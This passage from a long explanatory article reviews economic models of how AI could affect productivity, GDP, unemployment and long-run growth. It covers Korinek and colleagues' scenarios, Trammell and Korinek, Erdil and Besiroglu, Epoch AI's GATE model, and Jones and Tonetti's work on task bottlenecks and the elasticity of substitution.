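| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. They chose the three to cover the range of published forecasts, so the middle one is not necessarily the most likely. They also write that nobody can yet rule out any of them.

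The MIT Stone Center averages the TFP gains over the six years from 2024 and gets 0.12 percentage points a year in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 2.10 in the extreme one. On that measure, Acemoglu's estimate is a little below the modest scenario, and Aghion and Bunel's is a little above the substantial one. The gains come late in the period. The scenarios barely differ before 2028, but in the last year of the substantial scenario TFP grows by 2.3 percent, compared with 1 percent without AI. Weak productivity figures in 2026 or 2027 would therefore do little to distinguish the modest scenario from the extreme one.

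Unemployment rises in the model because people who lose cognitive jobs need time to find other work. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find a job moves between cognitive and other occupations. The substantial and extreme scenarios assume that such moves become harder because many people would attempt them at once. Pay in cognitive occupations also adjusts slowly. In a year, it closes half of the gap between its current level and the level at which everyone would be employed.

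That speed is a guess, and it determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or lose their jobs. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible pay, cognitive wages are 42 percent below the path without AI, but only 2.6 percent of these workers are unemployed. If pay hardly adjusts, their wages are 2.8 percent above that path and their unemployment rate reaches 24 percent. GDP varies much less with the speed of adjustment, ranging from 29 to 37 percent above the path without AI.

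### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In every scenario GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP, because AI also leads people to invest more. A more productive economy can use more equipment of every kind, and automated tasks need machines instead of workers. Both effects raise the return to capital, from 6.5 to 7.0 percent a year in the substantial scenario, so investors build more.

The capital stock in that scenario is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. With a capital share of 40 percent, the extra capital adds about 5.5 percent to output, and TFP adds 3.1 percent. The total of 8.6 percent is close to the model's 8.3 percent, which is lower partly because more people are out of work. The automation share affects output even though it does not appear in Hulten's formula, because replacing a person with AI requires more capital than helping one does, even when the cost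 saving is the same.

The size of this effect depends on how readily people supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. They acknowledge that saving at historical rates would not provide this much capital in five years, but argue that investors worldwide finance computing equipment and that builders can install it within a year or two. Under this assumption, GDP in the extreme scenario is 32.4 percent above the path without AI. It is 21.3 percent above if the capital stock grows by 1 percent instead of 3, and 43.3 percent above if investors supply unlimited capital at an unchanged return. The assumption also affects whether average pay rises or falls.

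A rough calculation suggests that the extreme scenario requires an unrealistic amount of investment. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts GDP in January 2030 at $33.56 trillion without AI and at $34.10 trillion, $36.34 trillion and $44.44 trillion in the three scenarios. In the model, the capital stock without AI is about 3.5 times annual GDP, or $117 trillion. The extreme scenario needs 56 percent more, or another $66 trillion. Nearly all of that has to be added between mid-2026 and 2030, at about $19 trillion a year. Ordinary investment in the model, which replaces worn-out equipment and lets capital grow by 2 percent a year, is only about $8 trillion annually.

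It is hard to see how the United States could more than triple its investment so quickly, even with foreign money. For the AI progress the scenario assumes, 21 percent is therefore probably a better guide to GDP than 32 percent, and even that would require about $39 trillion of extra capital. The substantial scenario would require about $16 trillion, or a little under $5 trillion a year, which would still be an enormous investment boom.

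### What the public's expectations imply

Korinek and colleagues also ran the model on the American public's expectations. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, chosen to represent the population. It asked them when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people would use AI for what it can do, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a worker it displaced would need to find a job in a new occupation. It did not ask them to forecast GDP.

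The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. The researchers treated this as 71 percent of cognitive work, or 44 percent of all tasks, which is close to the extreme scenario. But the median respondent expected people to use AI for only 40 percent of what it could do, and about half of that use to be automation. The median respondent also expected displaced workers to need about eight months to find new work.

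In the model, these answers lead to GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, growth of 5.3 percent a year and unemployment of 4.6 percent. These figures are medians across the 3,259 people who answered every question needed for 2030. The middle half of them implied GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent.

The result is almost the same as the substantial scenario, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers used that scenario's values for everything the survey did not ask about, including how readily people supply capital. It is also doubtful that eight tasks are enough to estimate the share of all cognitive work AI could do. When the survey asked people in cognitive occupations about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do the work that takes up 27 percent of their hours by 2030, far below the 71 percent inferred from the list of tasks.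 Using 27 percent would reduce the TFP gain by more than half. People may know their own work better than they know bookkeeping or contract law, or they may be reluctant to see themselves as replaceable.

### What the calculation leaves out

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. If drafting in the law office rises tenfold, the formula, applied in logarithms, predicts that output will rise to 3.2 times its original level, whatever σ is. The true figure is 1.8 times when σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times when σ is 2. Korinek and colleagues therefore solve their model exactly, with σ at 0.5. In the extreme scenario, multiplying the four factors gives a TFP gain of about 15 percent, while the full model gives 13.4 percent.

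The correction grows as AI gets better at a fixed set of tasks. If AI did the substantial scenario's 12 percent of the work at no cost, the TFP gain would be about 16 percent by their formula. Productivity could then rise further only if AI took on more of the work or the remaining work improved.

The sum also leaves out new products. Its weights come from what people already buy, so a medicine that does not exist yet has a weight of zero. Korinek and colleagues allow new tasks to appear for workers, but those tasks only replace lost work and do not widen the range of what the economy produces. Their model also omits the value of what people do with AI at home, most of which is outside GDP.

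The model also omits AI's effects on physical work, covering only cognitive tasks. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics. They also leave out improvements in work that machines were already doing before 2024, such as running a warehouse's conveyor belts, even though these improvements could raise growth and support the labour share.

Other omissions make the estimates too high. The theorem assumes prices equal costs, but Aghion and Bunel point out that a few large firms dominate the supply of data and computing power. If those firms charge far more than their costs, businesses that use AI will save less. Aghion and Bunel also fear the large firms will keep out new competitors, as they believe happened after the digital boom of the 1990s. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, people who lose their jobs never cut spending enough to put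 others out of work, so even the extreme scenario has no recession caused by weak demand.

The most important omission for the highest growth forecasts is the effect that research has on automation. Acemoglu's formula and Aghion and Bunel's cover only the production of existing goods and services. Korinek and colleagues include research, but in their model AI helps research only by making the economy richer, which enlarges the research budget. In the extreme scenario, the larger budget raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent by 2030. New ideas never make AI more capable in the model, because the scenarios fix AI's progress in advance. The researchers say their estimate of the research effect is therefore likely to be a lower bound.

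## Growth when machines can do all the work

The highest growth forecasts rest on the argument that machines could remove the limit that labour places on growth. Production needs both labour and capital, but an economy can build only the capital, so a limited number of workers holds growth back. If machines could replace people in every task, the economy could build everything that production needs, and growth would depend on how quickly machines can build more machines.

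Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at currently no more than one, so adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. Rich economies have kept growing because new technology makes each hour of work more productive.

Labour once grew along with output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, point out that for most of history, more food supported more people, who produced more food and more ideas. Growth sped up over the centuries until birth rates fell and higher output no longer led to a larger population. AI workers would restore the link between output and labour. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that the data on the distant past are poor, but the theory also explains why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century.

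### Machines that build machines

In the simplest version of the argument, machines are perfect substitutes for people:

Y = AK + BL.

Y is output, K is capital and L is the number of workers. B is what a worker produces in a year, and A is what one unit of capital produces in a year. Since machines are part of output, A also measures how many machines one machine can build in a year. People invest a share s of output in new machines, and a fraction d of the existing machines wears out annually, so

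yearly change in K = sY − dK.

As machines multiply, the workers' contribution, BL, becomes a tiny part of output. The growth rate of both capital and output then approaches

growth = sA − d.

Machines that can do every task bring fast growth only if they also produce a lot relative to what they cost. Suppose $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year, people invest 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. Then $12 of the $40 goes into new machines. Of that, $5 replaces worn-out machines, and the other $7 makes the stock 7 percent larger. If the machines were twice as productive, growth would be 19 percent. But if $100 of machines produced less than about $17 a year, the new machines would not replace all those that wear out.

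If A is fixed, growth stays at 7 percent and output doubles about every ten years. If better technology raises A by 3 percent a year, the growth rate itself rises, in this example from 7 percent to 11 percent after ten years, 17 percent after twenty and 24 percent after thirty. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to concentrate on improving machines once labour is no longer the scarce input, which makes a rising A more likely. The labour share meanwhile falls towards zero, but that alone does not determine what happens to wages.

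Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough in response to new wealth to cancel the acceleration in growth. Saving could fall that fast only if extra consumption lost its appeal more and more quickly as people got richer. In the example, a dollar put into machines earns 35 cents a year after accounting for wear, which is a strong reason to postpone spending. Income would also move from wage earners to owners of capital, who currently save more of it.

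Growth of this kind can begin before machines replace people everywhere, because it only requires machines that can build machines. Suppose making consumer goods still takes people, with 40 percent of that industry's income going to capital and 60 percent to labour. If the capital stock grows by 7 percent a year, consumption grows by 0.4 × 7, or 2.8 percent. In this special case, growth speeds up while the labour share in consumer goods stays constant. This case is unlikely because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between people and machines in that industry.

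### Full automation through rising wages

Full automation might not require further breakthroughs. Suppose engineers already know how to build a machine that does everything a worker does, but it costs $2 million. If wear and the investor's return come to 10 percent of that price each year, using the machine costs $200,000 a year. No firm would buy one to replace a worker who earns $60,000 a year. But if wages rise by 2 percent a year and the machine's cost stays the same, the worker becomes as expensive as the machine after 61 years. Firms then start to buy the machines, and the economy can add labour by investing in more of them.

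In Trammell and Korinek's model of this process, firms begin building such machines when

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α),

where θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital can replace and α is the share of income that goes to ordinary equipment. A better machine has a higher θ, which brings the date forward. Even if θ never changes, capital per worker keeps rising in a growing economy and eventually passes the threshold. Trammell and Korinek conclude that an era of rapid growth and a collapsing labour share will probably come at some point, whether or not it is near.

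This is a good argument about the very long run, but it is little help in predicting the coming decades. If the machine cost $20 million instead of $2 million, wages would take 177 years to catch up. The argument also assumes that a machine able to do all work is possible at some price, and that nothing stops wages from rising in the meantime.

### Natural resources

A common objection is that an economy cannot build more land or minerals, however many machines it has. Trammell and Korinek test this by giving natural resources a constant share of income. Let α now be the share that goes to inputs an economy can build, and let g be the growth of technology. In the long run these inputs grow as fast as output, so

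growth = g + α × growth,

which gives

growth = g/(1 − α).

If capital's share of income is 33 percent before full automation and technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth is 1/0.67, or about 1.5 percent a year. Under full automation, machines also do what labour did, and natural resources, with perhaps 5 percent of income, are the only input that can't be built. The share of inputs that can be built is then 95 percent, and growth rises to 1/0.05, or 20 percent a year. Natural resources prevent the growth rate from rising forever, but it is still more than ten times higher than before automation.

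The result is very sensitive to the share of income that resources receive.

| Natural resources' share of income | Long-run growth if technology improves 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% |

An economy may also take a very long time to reach these rates. In the earlier example, with a 5 percent resource share and 1 percent technology growth, output would grow by 7.7 percent a year at first, 11 percent after fifty years and 14 percent after a hundred. Over the next few decades, growth depends more on how productive the machines are at the start than on the long-run formula.

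On the other hand, the formula holds technology growth at 1 percent, while a larger economy could do more research. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating if the returns to research and the returns to scale in reproducible inputs add up to more than one. They take the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues, whose estimate implies that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 percent. If resources receive 5 percent of income, the returns to scale in reproducible inputs are 0.95. The total is 1.27, so resources would have to receive about a third of income to prevent the acceleration. This assumes that machines can also do the research.

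The resource objection is stronger if resources and machines are poor substitutes. With an elasticity of substitution below one and a fixed supply of resources, the resource share of income rises from 5 percent towards 100 percent as the number of machines grows. If the elasticity is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in machines raises output only 17-fold, and the resource share reaches 84 percent. Without better technology, no number of machines could raise output more than 20-fold. Even so, a 20-fold rise equals 16 years of growth at 20 percent a year.

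There is little sign that such a limit is close. Trammell and Korinek report that the resource share is below 5 percent and not noticeably rising, and that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the earth's surface. Land may be a tighter limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that 1.5 million of the 100 million habitable square kilometres are built up. If output needed land in proportion, it could grow 67-fold before land ran out, which would take 23 years at 20 percent a year. Resources will eventually limit growth, but they don't rule out a few decades of very fast growth first. How quickly anyone could build the power plants and factories is a separate constraint.

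### The cost of a digital worker

Whether real machines would be productive enough depends mostly on what it costs to build an AI system that does one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu use a model with digital workers, ordinary capital and no technological progress. They define explosive growth as world output at least 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. Ignoring wear, their model gives

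growth ≈ 1,262 × s/c^0.7,

where s is the share of output that people invest and c is the cost of a digital worker in dollars. From an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and the chip prices of 2023, they put c at about $15,000. If people invest 20 percent of output, growth is then 30 percent a year.

This means $100 of capital would produce about $150 of output a year. In the United States today it produces about $29, even with people doing most of the work. The difference comes from the assumption that $15,000 buys the equivalent of an average American worker.

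Growth also depends heavily on how fast capital wears out. *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, assumes that 30 percent of computing equipment and 6.5 percent of other capital wear out each year. At those rates, growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model drops from 30 percent to about 7 percent. They acknowledge that if capital wears out quickly, people would need to invest about 40 percent of output, as some East Asian countries have done, to reach 30 percent growth.

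The cost estimate could be far too low or too high. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computation, a digital worker would cost $150,000, and the machines would wear out faster than people replaced them. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave robots out of the calculation, though they mention that industrial robots cost about $100,000 each. Adding that to the cost of every worker would cut growth to about 7 percent, even before accounting for wear. But chip prices halve roughly every two and a half years, and better software could make digital workers cheaper still. By this calculation, growth of 30 percent is plausible only if costs fall below their 2023 level.

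### Epoch AI's GATE model

The formulas above describe an economy that is already fully automated. GATE also simulates the transition. In the model, investment pays for more chips, better chips and better software. These determine effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. Better software improves every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only when somebody buys new chips.

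Training AI with more effective compute widens the range of tasks it can do. Compute not used for training runs digital workers that do those tasks alongside people. The extra output pays for more investment, which leads to more automation. A single imaginary planner chooses how much to consume, invest and spend on research so that a typical household is as well off as possible over time.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, reports growth of 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3 percent while automation is under way. In the model, compute investment can exceed 10 percent of world output, and most tasks become automatable within two decades. With the default settings, growth reaches 23 percent in 2027 and passes 30 percent when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. Epoch AI considers the 2027 figure extremely unlikely, and the economists Seth Benzell and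 Andrey Fradkin put the chance of that at about one in a thousand in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

A few inputs have a large influence on these dates:

- Full automation takes 10^36.5 operations of effective training compute, about 63 billion times the largest training run at the start. The figure comes from a 2020 estimate by Cotra, and the range that Epoch AI considers runs from 10^33 to 10^41.
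- AI can do 20 percent of tasks at roughly 10^30.5 operations. A later start would concentrate automation in a shorter period.
- Every task becomes automatable eventually, and AI can replace people in physical work without the cost of robots.
- Expanding the supply of chips quickly is expensive, with costs that rise much more steeply than for ordinary equipment.

The elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, affects how much growth comes before full automation. The model sets it to about 0.6 by default. Benzell and Fradkin object to using one value for every pair of tasks, such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus. They also see little justification for the curve relating compute to automation. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praises the model's treatment of computing but doubts that the elasticity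 would stay constant as AI changes from assisting skilled workers to supervising them.

GATE leaves out general technological progress, including any effect of AI on research outside computing, which makes its growth rates too low. But by default it gives natural resources no share of income, so its main results do not test whether limited resources would hold back growth. Epoch AI says the results depend on the inputs and are not its own forecasts, and it trusts the general pattern more than the numbers.

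The investment results give a good reason for that caution. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 125 times the $200 billion the model uses as its starting figure for actual spending on compute. The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and automating their work sooner is very valuable. Real investors don't know that full automation is possible and can't capture all of its benefits. Yet when Epoch AI added both problems to the model, AI investment fell only from 24 to 15 percent of world output. The model must be missing something else important, so its dates deserve little weight.

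The connection between full automation and fast growth is more robust. Epoch AI also ran a version of GATE that included both investment problems and kept workers from moving to new tasks. Growth was then 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still passed 30 percent around full automation. This result is similar to that of Y = AK + BL and has the same main weakness, because GATE also assumes that machines can do all the work cheaply.

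### Nine objections

Supposing that AI can do nearly all tasks, Erdil and Besiroglu rate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are huge, and enforcement gets harder as AI gets cheaper | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Use of land and energy could grow about a hundredfold | 10–33% |
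| Automation takes many decades | It would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest, and the last tasks add the most | 10–33% |
| AI is too hard to align for wide use | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | Official GDP estimates have had little consistent bias | 10–33% |
| Research becomes too hard | More digital workers could be enough | 1–10% |
| People prefer human-made goods | This probably covers only 5 to 10 percent of tasks | 1–10% |
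| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physics limits growth | The limits are very far away | 1–10% |

The reply on regulation relies partly on Britain's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans. This shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from foreigners, but it is weaker evidence about whether a government can limit a technology's use at home, as many have done with nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI is more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, because a country that held back would risk falling behind its rivals militarily.

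On equipment, they point out that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15 percent, so explosive growth of 30 percent would be only twice the best rate on record. But China could buy machines and copy methods that already existed elsewhere. A world economy growing at 30 percent would have no richer country to learn from, though it would have AI to help build the equipment.

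The objection that automation may be slow is harder to dismiss. If output grew 10,000-fold over 80 years at a steady rate, growth would be only about 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth would surge late in the period, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Their reply holds only if AI eventually automates those tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all tasks, and call any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. Their ratings of the individual objections suggest a figure below even odds. If the first five objections each had a 20 percent chance of being right, the other four each had a 5 percent chance, and all were independent, the chance that all nine are wrong would be about 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu go higher because they expect that if one objection is wrong,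 the others are more likely to be wrong too. If large numbers of AI systems turn out to be very good at solving problems, they could find ways around several bottlenecks at once. That is plausible for shortages of energy or equipment, but less so for laws and for customers who want to deal with a person.

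## Growth when some tasks still need people

Even a few essential tasks that still need people can keep growth far below the rates possible under full automation. When σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks, is below one, these tasks limit total output, however well machines do everything else. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford built the most detailed model of this limit in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, US growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation follows its historical pattern. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

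### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the basic mechanism in 1967. Coey (2025) illustrates it with an economy that makes only housing and computer code, where people always want equal amounts of each. Suppose there are 100 workers and each produces one unit, so 50 build housing and 50 write code. If coders become twice as productive, some can move into housing, and output of each good rises from 50 to 67 units. The next doubling raises it to 80 units, and the one after that to 89. Even if writing code took no labor, output of each good could only reach 100, with everybody building houses. Growth therefore falls toward zero while coding productivity keeps doubling.

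In what economists call Baumol's cost disease, the sector that doesn't improve takes up a growing share of the economy's workers and spending. Jones says in his talk *AI and Economic Growth* (2025) that growth depends on "what's essential and yet hard to improve".

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Automating another task spreads the existing machines more thinly but lets workers concentrate on the tasks that remain. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of the results, bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth can still explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

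### Computers as a test case

Computing is the best historical example of one input becoming almost free. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's estimate that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet growth in US income per person stayed at about 2 percent a year. Jones's explanation, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), is that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He also suggests that inventions such as electricity and computers may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI could be just the next such invention.

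Computers' share of income gives some evidence about σ. When something becomes much more plentiful, its share of income rises if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent.

This is evidence that σ is below one, but weaker evidence that it is far below one. If computers had done the same tasks since 2000 and computing had grown 100-fold relative to total output, the fall in their share from 4.3 to 3.0 percent would imply a σ of about 0.93, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Computers also took on many new tasks in those years, which would have raised their share, so σ is probably lower than 0.93, though the share alone can't show how much lower.

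### What perfect machines would add

A short formula gives the gain if machines do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes. Let s be those tasks' share of all spending, and measure every quantity relative to its starting level. The formula for the law office in the first section then becomes

output^((σ−1)/σ) = s × x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × y^((σ−1)/σ),

where x is the amount of the tasks that machines perfect and y is the amount of all the others. When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so the term containing x shrinks to zero as x grows without limit. Since y stays at 1, this leaves

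output^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s,

which gives

output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. For cognitive labour, Jones and Tonetti use one third of GDP, which is half of the income that goes to workers. The last row of the table shows what happens if machines perfect nearly every task.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
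|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive labour (one third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All but 5% of spending | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Unlimited cognitive work raises output by only 19 percent if σ is 0.3, but more than triples it if σ is 0.75. Conversable Economist reports the same 19 percent from Jones's published article, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

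The 2 percent figure for software covers only what software does now, so it is a poor guide to what better software could do for the economy. If a new program can review contracts or drive a lorry, machines have taken over another task and s increases.

The formula also assumes that the people who used to do the perfected tasks add nothing elsewhere. If those tasks are a third of the economy, and former cognitive workers double the labour in the remaining human tasks while the capital used for other tasks stays the same, output rises by 48 percent instead of 19 with σ at 0.3. Spread over twenty years, that gain would add about 2 percentage points a year to growth, roughly doubling the US rate until the effect ran out.

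### How much automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti use their model to estimate how much of past US growth came from automation. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people. This gives

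TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

Baseline growth is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus any general gains, such as better allocation of resources. Most of the data are official figures for US private business from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti also study agriculture since 1950, and the computer, car, retail and software industries from 1987 to 2017.

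Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an AI research tool in ChatGPT. They asked it to list essential tasks in each sector, including 100 for the car industry. Each task had to have existed in 1950 and be something a person could do. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task in different years. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

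Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining human task. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are the reverse.

Their calculation starts from output per worker, adjusted for changes in the labour share. This measure grew 2.3 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points. That leaves at most −0.1 percent a year for baseline growth. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year, so all of that growth must have come from machines improving faster than people. Capital received about 35 percent of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

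Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the ones they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent as it did. Further improvements in machines would therefore have mattered less and less to the economy. Total factor productivity growth would have been at least 1 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent.

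Their robustness checks show how much the results for private business depend on σ and on the AI tool's estimates.

| Assumptions | Baseline growth, at most | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost without new automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1% | 0.1 points | – |

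A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The last row weakens the argument most. If machines took over tasks at half the rate the AI tool estimated, baseline growth could explain nearly all of TFP growth, and there would be little evidence that automation was its main source. The estimated loss also varies by sector, from 57 percent for cars and 50 percent for both retail and software to 28 percent for agriculture and 20 percent for computers.

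The 87 percent figure is much less certain than it looks. In the January 2026 draft, the loss was essentially all of TFP growth, and Jones and Tonetti warned that the use of ChatGPT was the "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the estimates many times to measure the uncertainty.

### Two simulations of the future

In the simulations, automation and research reinforce each other. People spend part of their income on research, which improves machines faster than it improves people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti run this model with two sets of assumptions, one based on the history of private business and the other on the computer industry. The figures below come from the March 2026 version.

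| | History continues | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer if past trends continue than if growth stays constant. In the long run, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, if 3 percent of tasks always need people. The two paths look the same for the first 75 years, so in this simulation, whether some tasks always need people makes little difference to anyone alive today.

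In the computer-industry simulation, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks. Infinite income is impossible, and the model leaves out natural resource limits, so the result is best read as extremely fast growth. The date is also too early for these assumptions, because the simulation begins in 2020 with growth at twice the actual rate. If the same process started in 2027, income would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

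Jones's slides from May 2026 show slightly faster growth in both simulations than before. In the faster one, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor.

Jones and Tonetti also work out when growth explodes if the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The answer depends on a measure of increasing returns,

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth.

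If Φ is above one, growth explodes. The historical numbers give a Φ of (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1, and the computer industry's give about 2. At the more exact historical value of 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, after a very long transition. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the historical automation rate would give a Φ of 1.3. So even the slow simulation is close to an eventual explosion, and it differs from the highest forecasts mainly in timing.

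### How far below one is σ?

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for σ on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. They cite a 2022 meta-analysis with a preferred estimate of 0.3, and two other studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates should be upper limits on σ, because they include workers being replaced when firms automate new tasks, which σ excludes.

Matthew Barnett reached a much higher figure in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a critical response, reports that he estimated people could do about 34 percent of tasks remotely and assumed that AI could automate roughly the same tasks. He then used the shift to remote work during the pandemic to estimate σ, which measures how well remote tasks replace others. A thousandfold increase in remote workers raises output 300-fold with his optimistic σ of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with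 his pessimistic value of 0.5.

The pandemic is weak evidence for a σ of 10. The tasks that moved online were the ones people could most easily do from home, so we can't learn much from them about cleaning or surgery. Government stimulus also supported output. But the value of 0.5 isn't a firm lower limit either, since it comes from a rough guess about how consumers in developing countries choose between food and other goods.

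A more basic problem is that σ may change as AI spreads, so high substitutability today doesn't rule out a bottleneck later. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* gives the example of an economy with accounting firms, which use mostly remote work, and bricklaying firms, which use mostly on-site work. Each firm needs some of both. Customers can easily switch from bricklaying to accounting, so the overall σ starts at about 10. But as remote work becomes abundant, the on-site work within each firm becomes the bottleneck. In one version of the model, σ then falls below one and output levels off at only 2.3 times its starting value.

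Firms may also reorganise work in ways that make people easier to replace. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that the gains from AI depend on whether the steps it can do are next to each other in a workflow. If a firm rearranges its work so that AI does ten steps in a row, people no longer have to check the work and pass it on between steps. The economist Philip Trammell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), expects automating the second half of a job to matter much more than automating the first half, because what a machine learns from one task can help it with others.

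Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, note that training an AI system for a task has a fixed cost, which is easier to recover when there is a lot of the work to do. In their model, how easily AI replaces labour therefore also varies with the amount of work.

Jones and Tonetti treat reorganisation as a new way of doing an old task. People have tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor, but the task is still tilling. This description fits many inventions, but it is less convincing when a firm redesigns a product so that a task becomes unnecessary, as when a shop moves online and no longer needs anyone to greet customers. σ seems likely to be below one for the next decade or two, but keeping it at 0.3 for a century is a much stronger assumption.

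### How quickly the human tasks disappear

Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering for this debate once people no longer do any of the tasks that limit growth, so the important question is how soon AI and robots can do those tasks. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that may need people for at least several decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040.

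The point about σ is correct, but 2030 looks early, given how slow and limited robots still are. Some tasks may also stay human because customers prefer a person. They would limit growth in total output less if they made up a small part of what people want to buy.

Critics also object that the historical simulation assumes slow automation from the start. Its data end in 2023, before AI had much effect on the economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that relationships estimated from more than 40 years of data will still hold as AI improves. Jones and Tonetti respond with the computer-industry simulation, in which automation is much faster. They describe their two simulations as extremes and expect the actual path to lie between them.

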